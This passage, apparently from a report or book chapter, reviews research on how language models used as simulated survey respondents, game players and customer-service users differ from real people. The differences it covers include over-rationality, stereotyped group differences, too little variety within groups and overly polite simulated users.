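In a game, the best choice depends on what other people will do, so a player who assumes they are rational can choose badly. Economists often study this with a contest in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they all work that out and pick 33, the best guess is 22, and if they all pick 22, it is 15. Perfectly rational players who know that everyone else is perfectly rational all pick 0.

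Real people stop reasoning after a step or two. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) collects average first guesses from earlier contests, which were 36.73 in a laboratory and between 18.91 and 25.47 in three newspaper competitions with thousands of entrants. The winning number in the laboratory would have been about 24, and anyone who picked 0 would have lost. A good simulation of this game has to stop reasoning where the people it represents do, and that point differs between groups. Readers of the *Financial Times* guessed about half as high as the laboratory groups.

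Older models had the opposite problem. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 both picked 50 in a three-player version, which suggests no strategic reasoning. But except for Llama, the models that Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues tested in *Strategizing with AI* (2025) guessed lower than people had, as if the other players would think further ahead than people do.

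Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check!*, also rated most models as less rational than people across a set of strategic games that included this contest. Only Google's text-bison scored higher than people overall, at 0.78 against 0.72. Most of the models they tested were older, and the score depends on what the researchers counted as rational. In several of the games, such as a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the rational move is to betray the other player or keep one's money out of a shared pot. A model that cooperates because its developers trained it to be nice will score as irrational, even if it understands the game.

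Matching markets are a cleaner test because ranking options truthfully is known to be a safe strategy. School districts and hospitals often ask applicants to rank their options and then use *deferred acceptance* to assign places. Each applicant applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and a school can drop an applicant it was holding for one it ranks higher. Nothing is final until the last round, so applicants never lose a place at a less popular school by applying to a popular one first. Nobody can gain by submitting a false ranking, but many people do so anyway, perhaps because they don't trust or fully understand the procedure.

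Hoshino and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the instructions from a human experiment with this procedure. The models submitted their true ranking 95% of the time on average, compared with about 55% for people. Under a modified procedure, which removes some wasteful assignments but occasionally rewards a false ranking, the models were truthful 87% of the time and people about 70%. The models were therefore truthful more often under the original procedure, where a true ranking is always the best choice, while people were truthful more often under the modified one.

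The models may have known the theory already. The prompts didn't name the procedures or say that truth-telling was the best strategy, but the models sometimes mentioned both in their reasoning. Prior knowledge could also explain why they did less well with *top trading cycles*, a more complicated procedure in which applicants exchange priorities. Truth-telling is always safe there too, but Gemini's truth-telling rate was mostly between 70% and 90%. The comparison with people is unfair in one respect, because Hoshino and colleagues were studying models that act on a person's behalf and didn't ask them to imitate a typical, possibly confused, applicant. A researcher who wanted to simulate such an applicant would have to overcome the models' tendency to choose the best strategy.

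### Knowing too much

Simulated people can also be too accurate on questions of fact. In 2023 Aher and colleagues used language models to rerun an experiment on the *wisdom of crowds*, the finding that the average of many people's guesses can be close to the truth even when most of the individual guesses are far off. With models including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most simulated participants gave the correct figure, even for a fact as obscure as the melting point of aluminium. Aher and colleagues called this *hyper-accuracy distortion*.

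Zhou and colleagues found that most models in their later set also answered five general-knowledge questions correctly regardless of the persona in the prompt, while human answers varied greatly. A persona specifies who is speaking, but it doesn't remove any of the model's knowledge. If a teacher tries out a quiz on simulated pupils, the quiz will therefore seem far too easy, and the simulation won't show which wrong answers real pupils would give.

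Models can also apply a simple rule more strictly than people do when there is no correct answer to look up. In one task from *CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychology experiments for comparing models with people, participants see the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judge whether the same hidden program is likely to produce 41. Only 2 of 11 people thought so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each said yes in all ten runs, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd. People seem to consider the odd-number rule but also notice that the examples are all in the teens and thirties. *CogGym* highlights this example because the gap was large, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are, only that the strongest models of 2026 can still settle on a rule that most people would not accept.

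### When the answers look human, or worse

The best evidence against a general tendency for models to be too rational comes from *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. It tested twelve models from 2022 to 2024 on 16 classic questions that people tend to answer irrationally. Six concern preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, and ten concern beliefs, such as whether a coin that has come up heads several times is now due to land tails. The researchers asked every question 100 times and classed each reply as rational, human-like (the irrational answer most people give) or neither.

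The table counts the questions on which more than half of a model's replies were of the given type, leaving out results that could easily be chance:

| Model | Preferences: human-like (of 6) | Preferences: rational (of 6) | Beliefs: rational (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Larger and newer models were more rational about beliefs but less rational about preferences. Claude 2 gave mainly human-like answers to one preference question, and its successor, Claude 3 Opus, to four. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power help models find the statistically correct belief, but they did not test either explanation.

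One of the preference questions may help explain how this fits with the gambling studies, in which models chose by expected value. In the first version, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the choice is between $1,500 in total for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs.

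Every option here has an expected value of $1,500, so calculating it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Nor does it give a reason to prefer a bet with known odds of 50% to an otherwise identical bet with unknown odds. People tend to prefer the known odds, and all four models in the table did so in every run. Qwen3, which followed expected value closely in Tak and colleagues' other tests, also strongly preferred the known odds. A model that calculates expected values will tend to pick the option with the highest one, but when the options tie, it may follow the patterns of human choice in its training text.

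The format of the replies probably mattered too. Bini and colleagues' template made the models choose before writing out any reasoning, and Liu and colleagues' models weren't close to expected value either when they answered without reasoning first. The questions are also famous, so the models may have memorized the published human answers. Even the "human-like" replies were less human than they appear, because the models gave the same answer in all 100 runs, while only a majority of people give it.

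Telling the models to answer as ordinary retail investors made little difference. On average across the twelve models, it reduced the share of rational answers about preferences by 3.9 percentage points and had no clear effect on answers about beliefs.

Bini and colleagues also tested the models' beliefs by showing them a chart of a fluctuating number and asking them to predict its next values. People tend to expect a high or low value to persist longer than it does. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided this error when predicting one step ahead, but made it when predicting five steps ahead. They also made it at one step when the prompt described the process behind the numbers in more detail, although such a description had made no difference to people. These models were therefore rational only some of the time, even on questions with a correct answer.

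On moral dilemmas, where there is no expected value to compute, models can be more biased than people. In 2025 Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared several models with a sample of Americans and found that the models preferred doing nothing more strongly than the people did, even when acting would have had better results. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording the question to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no" could reverse their advice. People didn't show this second bias.

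Over-rationality is therefore a serious risk when a task has a best answer that the model can calculate or has learned in training, as with gambles of unequal value, well-known matching procedures, probability puzzles and general knowledge. Reasoning before answering makes it much worse for gambles, though a model that has already learned the answer can be too correct without reasoning. There is much less reason to expect over-rationality when the options are equally good or the question is a moral one. The greater concern there is biases that are stronger than people's or that people don't have. In strategic games, models can reason either less or more than people. Older models often reasoned less in the number-guessing contest, and some later ones reasoned too much, so a simulation that matches people with one model may well stop matching them with its successor.

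## Stereotyped groups and too little variety

A simulated sample can exaggerate the differences between groups, and it can contain too little variety within each group. Critics often call both errors stereotyping, but they have different consequences and can occur separately. Either can be present even when the overall result is exactly right.

Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another group of equal size support a policy, but a simulation puts support at 90% and 10%. Total support is 50% in both cases, so a pollster who checks only the total will miss the error. The simulation has widened the gap between the groups from 10 points to 80 and made each group more uniform. Two randomly chosen members of the same group would disagree 49.5% of the time in reality (2 × 0.55 × 0.45), but only 18% of the time in the simulation (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

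The two errors are easier to separate with the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

total variance = variance between groups + variance within groups

If support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, and half of everyone is in favour, the total variance is 0.25 for both the real and the simulated people. The real groups' averages lie 0.05 on either side of the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025, or 1% of the total. The simulated groups' averages lie 0.40 on either side, so the variance between them is 0.40² = 0.16, or 64% of the total. A simulated person's group is therefore a much better guide to their view than a real person's group, which is almost no help.

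If a simulation gets the overall split on a yes-or-no question right, exaggerating the differences between groups also means understating the variation within them, because the total variance is fixed (at 0.25 for an even split). On a longer scale, one error can occur without the other. For example, two groups of equal size might rate a politician at 60 and 40 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 25 within each group. If a simulation gets both averages right but has a standard deviation of only 5 within each group, group membership accounts for 80% of the variance instead of 14%, because so little of the variation is within the groups.

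### Exaggerated differences between groups

Smith and colleagues at Pew Research Center compared digital twins, built from profile information about individuals, with high-quality opinion polls. They concluded in a September 2026 report that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. If a simulation estimates that 98% of people hold a view when 75% do, it shrinks the dissenting minority from 25% to 2%.

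Pew's own research depends on interviewing people, but academics with no polling business have found the same exaggeration. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from a version of the World Values Survey covering 63 countries. The personas contained only a few facts, such as age, sex and education, plus political views and party for the Americans. For each question, the researchers calculated how much of the variance in answers each trait explained among real people and among simulated ones.

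The largest contrast the researchers highlight is in Americans' confidence in banks, where political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real answers and up to about 67% in simulated ones. The exaggeration appeared for nearly every combination of question and trait, and it remained when they used a measure that treats the answers as unordered categories. Larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the small Llama model, and often more strongly.

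Chen and colleagues also found that the models inflated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold, but that alone wouldn't produce a figure like 67%. If the political groups' averages were four times as far from the overall average, the variance between groups would be 16 times as large. If the variance within groups stayed the same, politics would then explain 16 × 1.5 / (16 × 1.5 + 98.5), or about 20% of the variance. So for the banks question, either the gap grew much more than fourfold, or the simulated members of each political group answered far more alike than real ones do, or both.

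The distortion matters to a company that uses a simulation to decide which customers to approach. Chen and colleagues found that the simulation picked the wrong group as most favourable in 50% to 72% of cases. A random choice among five groups would be wrong 80% of the time, so the models may have had some useful information, but hardly enough to plan a campaign. In up to 41% of the cross-cultural cases, the simulation also showed a split between groups that was absent among real people.

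Exaggeration also makes predictions about individuals worse. The researchers used real data to build a table that predicts each person will give the most common answer among people with the same demographic traits. No model was more accurate than the table on the American questions, and on the World Values Survey the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. The table also ignores differences between people with the same traits, but the answer it predicts is the one they most often gave.

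Changing a single word in the persona can shift a model's answers. AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, showed true and false news headlines to GPT-5.4 mini, Nemotron 3 Nano, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, and had the models report their emotions as people of various races, ages and genders. The Black and White personas differed by more than chance in 84 comparisons, and the Black persona had the more negative emotions in 82 of those. The pattern held even for headlines unrelated to race. The study didn't compare the personas with real readers, so it doesn't show how far these differences depart from reality.

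### Attitudes that fit together too neatly

Real people hold combinations of opinions that don't match party platforms. A churchgoing conservative may want higher taxes on the rich, and a committed environmentalist may oppose immigration. Political scientists use *constraint* to mean how closely people's opinions on different issues are tied together. When constraint is high, you can predict someone's view on abortion fairly well from their view on gun control.

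Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared constraint in 28 language models with constraint in the 2024 General Social Survey, using 52 attitude questions. They estimated the correlation between each pair of answers with a method suited to ordered categories, then calculated how much of the total variation lies along the *first principal component*, the weighted combination of all the answers that captures the most variation. For political opinions, this component is often something like a left-right scale.

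A simplified case shows how sensitive this measure is. If all 52 answers correlated equally with one another, at r, the first component would account for

(1 + 51 × r) / 52

of the variation. At r = 0.1 that is about 12%, and at r = 0.4 it is 41%. A modest tightening of every link therefore turns a public with many separate disagreements into one that differs mainly along a single line. Barrie and Cerina's second measure uses the determinant of the table of correlations, which is 1 when the answers are unrelated and falls to 0 when one of them can be worked out exactly from the others.

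Across the models, simulated people had substantially higher constraint than real ones, meaning that their attitudes were more closely tied to one another. The models overemphasised the main dimension of disagreement and missed the secondary patterns that cut across it. When Barrie and Cerina accounted for the demographic traits in the personas, constraint fell much further for the simulated people than for the real ones. The traits therefore explained much more of the connection between the simulated people's attitudes.

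This is to be expected if the model bases most of its answers on the persona's few facts. If the prompt describes a conservative man of 60, the model gives a typical answer about guns, another about taxes and another about immigration, all based on that description. A real man's answers can also depend on things the prompt leaves out, such as his brother-in-law, his union membership or a bad experience with a hospital.

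Some of the difference may come from noise in the human answers, because carelessness and passing moods make people's opinions look less connected than they are. If only 61% of the variance in each answer is stable, as in the retest described earlier, a correlation of 0.5 between two stable views appears in the survey as about 0.31 (0.5 × 0.61). A simulation without that noise would look more constrained even if it reproduced the underlying views correctly. It would still be a poor substitute for survey data, and noise can't easily explain why demographic traits account for so much more of the constraint in the models than in people.

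The result seems to conflict with the third study by Argyle and colleagues, in which the links between GPT-3's answers were about as strong as those between people's. But each prompt in that study contained a person's answers to eleven other questions, so the prompts for two people with the same demographic profile could still differ in many ways. GPT-3 was also a base model. Either difference could explain why its simulated voters were less uniform.

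A researcher studying polarisation with a simulated sample whose opinions were too strongly correlated would find two coherent camps and too few people between them. A political campaign using such a sample as a focus group would miss the voters who agree with each party on different issues, and who might be open to persuasion.

### Groups as outsiders see them

Researchers began measuring caricature in models' free text before large comparisons with surveys were common. In *Marked Personas* (2023), Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe people of different races and genders, then looked for the words that most distinguished one group's portrayals from another's. Both models' portrayals contained racial stereotypes more often than those people wrote from the same prompts. Many of the distinguishing words were flattering, such as praise for a group's strength or resilience,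 so a search for insults would have missed them.

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) defined caricature more exactly in *CoMPosT*. A simulation is a caricature if it meets two conditions. First, its answers must differ recognisably from those the model gives with no particular persona, which the researchers checked by training a classifier to tell them apart. Second, the answers must reflect the persona's general character more than the topic of the question. For example, a simulated retired woman asked about a new bus route might talk mostly about her grandchildren and her knitting.

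They measured the second tendency by turning texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then placing each simulated answer on a scale between texts about the persona with no topic and texts about the topic with no persona. GPT-4's answers were most prone to caricature when it played political or marginalised groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. An advantage of this method is that it needs no human answers, but without them it can't be used to distinguish exaggeration from a real preoccupation. For example, a simulated retired woman who talks mostly about her grandchildren may be a caricature, or may resemble some real retired women.

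In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argued that a model told to answer as a member of a group is likely to draw on what outsiders write about that group, which they call *misportrayal*. This happens because text on the internet rarely states who wrote it. For example, a blind person who reviews a restaurant has no reason to mention being blind, so a model can't connect the review with blind people. The words "blind person" occur more often in text about blindness, much of it written by people who can see.

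Wang and colleagues' second claim is that language models *flatten* groups, losing the variety within them. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, and the most likely answer for a group leaves out the members who think differently. They consider this especially harmful to groups that outsiders have often spoken for. If a company consults simulated disabled users instead of disabled people, it may mistake the assumptions of people without disabilities for first-hand evidence.

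Researchers compared four models, including GPT-4, with 3,200 people in studies covering 16 demographic identities. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, while others answered as they imagined a member would. For a number of the groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers, and they also varied less than those of real members. Suggesting an identity through a typical name instead of stating it, and raising the temperature, reduced these problems without removing them.

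The comparison matters because outsiders are given the same task as the model. Without it, a gap between simulated and real blind people might only show that language models are poor at acting. But the argument depends on how much a group's members have written about themselves. Nurses, veterans and parents of small children often identify themselves as such online, so a model may have learned a good deal directly from them.

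The more recent *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys of Americans and Canadians, on topics from health and crime to technology and values. On specific questions, the models erased real differences between groups in access to services and other aspects of everyday life, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. This fits the argument fairly well, because outsiders write much more about what such groups supposedly believe than about everyday matters such as how long their members wait to see a doctor.

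The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Companies sometimes promote simulated respondents as a way to reach these groups, since they are harder to recruit. Overall, the survey's average answer was a more accurate estimate for particular groups than the models' answers for those groups.

### How much variety goes missing

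The best-known early warning about lost variety is *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024), by the political scientist James Bisbee and colleagues. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas based on real participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and had it rate how each persona felt towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the human averages, but individual ratings varied less. Relationships in the data, such as how much warmer one kind of voter feels towards a group than another kind does, also often differed from those in the human data.

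Ahn and colleagues used four datasets to measure how much less simulated answers vary than human ones. The table gives the median ratio of simulated to human standard deviations across questions, and the square of that ratio, which compares the variances.

| Human data | Model | Ratio of SDs | Ratio of variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Twin-2K-500, the survey behind those twins | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.58 | 0.34 |
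| SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments | A model fine-tuned on 170 of the experiments | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| American National Election Studies, 2016 | GPT-3 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A model fine-tuned on human answers has the lowest ratio, so training on human data doesn't guarantee a human amount of variety. GPT-3, the oldest model, has the highest. It also had no assistant training, and such training probably narrows a model's output. But GPT-3's ratio comes from only four questions, and its varied answers were still mostly assigned to the wrong people.

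A narrow spread can mislead a researcher who uses simulated respondents to plan a human study, because the number of participants needed to detect a difference of a given size is proportional to the variance. A researcher relying on a pilot with the GPT-4.1 twins would typically recruit only about 40% of the people the study needs. The difference, measured in standard deviations, would also look about 1.6 times (1/0.63) as large as it is.

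A ratio below 1 is a fault if the answers are meant to be a realistic sample of people, but not necessarily if they are meant to forecast individuals. Forecasts should vary less than people's actual answers because noise can't be forecast, and less still when the forecaster knows little about each person. The GPT-4.1-mini twins accounted for about 5.3% of the variance in how people departed from the average. The best forecasts with so little information would have a spread roughly 0.23 (√0.053) times the human one. The twins' ratio of 0.58 is too high for good forecasts of individuals and too low for a realistic sample, which would have a ratio near 1. A single set of answers can't serve both purposes unless the model knows far more about each person.

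Stretching the simulated answers to the right standard deviation wouldn't fully repair the sample, because the model also changed the shape of the distributions. Ahn and colleagues compared *skewness*, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, in Peng and colleagues' studies. Across questions, the skewness of the simulated answers correlated at 0.40 with that of the human answers. As a check, Ahn and colleagues shifted and narrowed the human answers to match the model's average and spread, then rounded them to points on the answer scale. The skewness of these altered answers still correlated at 0.75 with that of the originals, so shifting, narrowing and rounding alone don't explain the model's lower correlation.

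Suchecki and Florès argue that simulated samples should also reproduce skipped questions, contradictory responses and barely coherent attitudes. They recommend checking whether simulated people with the same profile are as unpredictable as real people with that profile. Current models tend to omit even the simplest signs of uncertainty. In a test by the survey company Verasight, quoted by FlowingData, about 3% of people answered "don't know" to questions about Donald Trump and the congressional elections, while the best model almost never did.

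### When differences shrink instead

Simulations sometimes exaggerate group differences, but several tests have found that they understate them, so researchers cannot correct the error simply by scaling the differences down. Verasight's reports give useful figures for particular groups, though the company sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated ones.

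For its first report, in 2025, Verasight surveyed 1,500 American adults and had several models simulate each of them from demographic and political facts. According to a passage FlowingData quotes, the models missed the real percentages for Trump's approval and the congressional vote by 4 to 23 points. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and it reached 15 for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* gives the average group error in that first study as 10 points, with errors of up to 30 points for the smallest groups.

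Some of the error for the smallest groups comes from the human survey. If a group has 50 people in the sample, chance alone gives the human percentage a margin of error of about 14 points either way, compared with 8 points for an average group of 150. A simulation could match the population perfectly and still appear wrong by several points, so the figure of 30 is weak evidence about the model. The error for Black respondents is harder to attribute to chance, since they would make up a larger part of a representative sample.

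Another Verasight study, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tested a simulation system called THESEUS. The system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Its average error was 6.6 points for the whole sample, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The simulation pulled every group towards an even split, and errors like these can cancel out in the total. For example, if 90% of one party and 10% of an equally large party support a policy, a simulation that gives 77% and 23% is 13 points off for each party but exactly right overall.

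Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Adding respondents averages out random variation, which is already small with 500, but can't remove an error that the model makes about every Democrat.

In a 2026 test, Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use software, compared simulated respondents with 604 real professionals on a survey about terminology. Its *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* reports that both groups pointed to the same conclusion, but the simulated respondents gave far fewer distinct answers. Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written trade article, gives the figures. A commercial platform supplied 120 simulated professionals, who used about a dozen labels, while the humans used more than 50. Terms containing "UX" (user experience)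 were the most common in both samples, at 84% for the simulation and about 70% for people. Among product managers, though, the simulated figure was 93% and the real one 44%.

Real product managers used UX terms much less often than the sample as a whole, but simulated ones used them more often. The simulation got the direction of the difference wrong as well as its size. This seems a worse error than the one Pipeline Mag describes, which is that the difference between professions shrank.

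The trade article contrasts this result with the exaggeration that Chen and colleagues found, and suggests that models may flatten differences between jobs while exaggerating those linked to identity. The two studies also differ in almost everything else. The first used a commercial product and a single open question about vocabulary, while Chen and colleagues used general-purpose models, demographic personas and multiple-choice questions about attitudes. The article dates both studies to October 2026, although Chen and colleagues' paper is from July.

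Both results could arise if a model gave every persona the most common answer for its group. If two groups support a policy at 55% and 45%, such a model would return 100% and 0%, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap. If the real figures are 90% and 60%, it would return 100% for both, and the 30-point gap would disappear. Real models are less extreme, but the same loss of variety within groups can widen some gaps and close others. It would also explain why Pew found exaggerated differences alongside nearly universal answers.

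Product managers don't quite fit this rule, because fewer than half of the real ones used UX terms. The result makes more sense if the job title had little influence on the model, so that it gave product managers the most common answer for professionals in general. THESEUS doesn't fit the rule at all, because it brought the parties closer together. Partisans usually have a clear majority view, so exaggerating each party's most common answer would drive them further apart.

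The direction of the error on the same question depends on the model. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports average ratings of the Democratic Party from three models and from real participants in the American National Election Studies. The last row subtracts the Republican rating from the Democratic one.

| Respondents | Human | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
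| Democrats | 73.4 | 90.3 | 84.2 | 55.1 |
| Independents | 42.2 | 58.7 | 56.6 | 39.3 |
| Republicans | 21.7 | 19.0 | 33.0 | 24.7 |
| Gap between the parties | 51.7 | 71.3 | 51.2 | 30.4 |

GPT-3.5 overstated the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' warmth towards the party by more than a third, and Falcon-40B understated it by about 40%. GPT-4 got the gap almost exactly right, but only because its simulated Democrats and Republicans were both about 11 points too warm. A researcher could have used GPT-4's answers to measure how divided voters are, but not how popular the party is.

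The direction of the error also depends on the topic. Ratto found that the same models understated differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. The findings of the two 2026 studies are therefore compatible, but they offer no general rule for correcting a simulation. Halving every simulated gap would make some comparisons more accurate and others less accurate, and it would not correct the order of the groups where the model had it wrong.

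## Agreeable behaviour and errors that build up over many steps

Language models share people's tendency to make themselves look good in personality questionnaires, for example by claiming to be calmer or more hard-working than they are, which psychologists call *social-desirability bias*. In 2024 Salecha and colleagues gave several models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, questions from a standard personality test and varied how many the models saw. When there were enough questions to reveal the purpose of the test, the answers moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait, such as more outgoing and less anxious. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.2 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 88% of the population. Reversing the wording of the questions reduced the shift but didn't remove it, so a habit of agreeing with every statement can't fully explain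 it. A simulated sample may therefore show a different personality in a long questionnaire than in a short one.

Simulated people can also be too cheerful. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Dodds and Danforth, 2025) compared people in Bangladesh with eight kinds of persona, including a Muslim and a political supporter, on questions about local culture. The models' text averaged 5.99 on a measure of positive sentiment, compared with 5.60 for the people's. The human answers also scored much better for empathy and credibility. A slightly cheerful tone matters more in a conversation than in a single answer, where it may do little harm.

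### Users who are easy to help

Much of the evidence on simulated users comes from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for testing AI assistants. The customer in each task has a goal, such as returning an air purifier. The assistant can look up and change orders but must follow the company's rules, and software checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Normally a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, people played the customer in 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant throughout.

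The people wrote much shorter and less polite messages than the simulators. GPT-4o used words such as "please" and "thanks" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% for people. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode in the air purifier task, the human customer typed only those and later couldn't say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o wrote in full sentences, confirmed the order number and the refund method, and finished in three turns.

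The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Simulators also rated the finished conversations higher than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the assistant seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the scale.

The study combines such differences in an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, it compares the simulator's rate *M* with the human rate *H*:

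score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o scores about 48 for politeness, calculated as 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3). The overall score averages many such scores with measures of task success and grading. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0 overall, while one group of people compared with another reached 92.7.

An obvious correction is to describe real customers in the prompt. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors:

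| | People | Usual prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Overall index | not reported | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The revised prompt made the simulator less polite and less quick to reveal everything, but it also made the simulator too uncertain and worsened its overall match to human behaviour. The test used only one prompt and one small model, so a better prompt might still work.

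The human customers in this study were paid participants playing a part, as were those in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was both the assistant and the simulated user. The researchers chose 18 shopping tasks on which the assistant's success rate with simulated users ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. The average with American participants was similar, at 45.2%, but the gaps were larger on some groups of tasks. With people, the assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that always failed with simulated users, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

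Part of that pattern is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs of each. A task that failed all five may have done so through bad luck, and would tend to go better on the next attempt with any user, simulated or human.

How closely the simulator matched real users also depended on who those users were. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and human success across difficulty levels was 11.7 points for the White speakers and 20.3 for the Black speakers. Limiting the simulator to one or two polite expressions per conversation narrowed the gap by 4.9 points for the Black speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but widened it by 2.4 for the White speakers. Giving the simulator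 a typical first name and a city narrowed the gap by 7.9 points for Indian participants but widened it by 8.6 for Kenyan participants. Some of these changes may be noise because there were so few tasks.

The choice of simulator alone can change an assistant's score. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same GPT-4o assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two tests could mistake the difference for progress in the assistant.

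### Training a model to play the user

If assistant training makes models too helpful to be convincing users, another option is to train a model on the user's side of real conversations. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flipping the Dialogue*, using Llama 3 8B, a base model, and 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o first summarised what each user wanted, leaving out the details. The researchers then trained the model to write each of the user's messages from that summary and the conversation so far. They also trained it to produce a special marker after the assistant's last reply to end the conversation.

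The resulting simulator, UserLM-8b, was much better at ending conversations at the right point. On a 0–100 scale that penalises stopping too early or too late, it scored 63.5, compared with 1.4 for GPT-4o and 15.3 for GPT-4o-mini. It also kept to its goal more reliably. When the assistant failed to answer a question and offered to talk about something else, UserLM-8b stuck to the original question 95% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o.

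Better assistants aren't reliably better or worse simulators. Naous and colleagues say in their abstract that "better assistants yield worse simulators", but their results are more mixed. When they compared smaller and larger versions of prompted Llama 3 and GPT-4o, the larger version in each family did better on three of six measures, although two of Llama 3's three improvements were tiny. In the τ-bench study with 31 simulators, stronger models were more realistic users within the GPT series, but other families showed no dependable trend.

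When UserLM-8b played the user in 65 maths and programming tasks, a GPT-4o assistant scored 57.4%, down from 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but no people played the user for comparison. UserLM-8b also left out more of the required information than the other simulators and often added demands that weren't in the task, and either could make an assistant fail for reasons unrelated to realism. In the τ-bench study, which did include human customers, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the index, well below GPT-4o's 71.2. It sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

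Training on real messages has produced more natural conversation, but the model also has to be able to follow a complicated task. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, try to get both by having a base model write several possible replies and an assistant model choose one without editing it. They report that this gave the best combination of accuracy and variety in their experiments. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) instead conditions the simulator on a numerical profile of a real user. With GPT and Gemini simulators, this method reproduced how the assistant failed with that user better than the others tested. But with Llama, a simulator without such a profile came closer to the human success rate of 61% than any of the methods did.

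The strongest evidence for training simulators is still the experiment by Suh and colleagues, in which real people preferred an assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator to the original assistant.

### Giving up and pushing back

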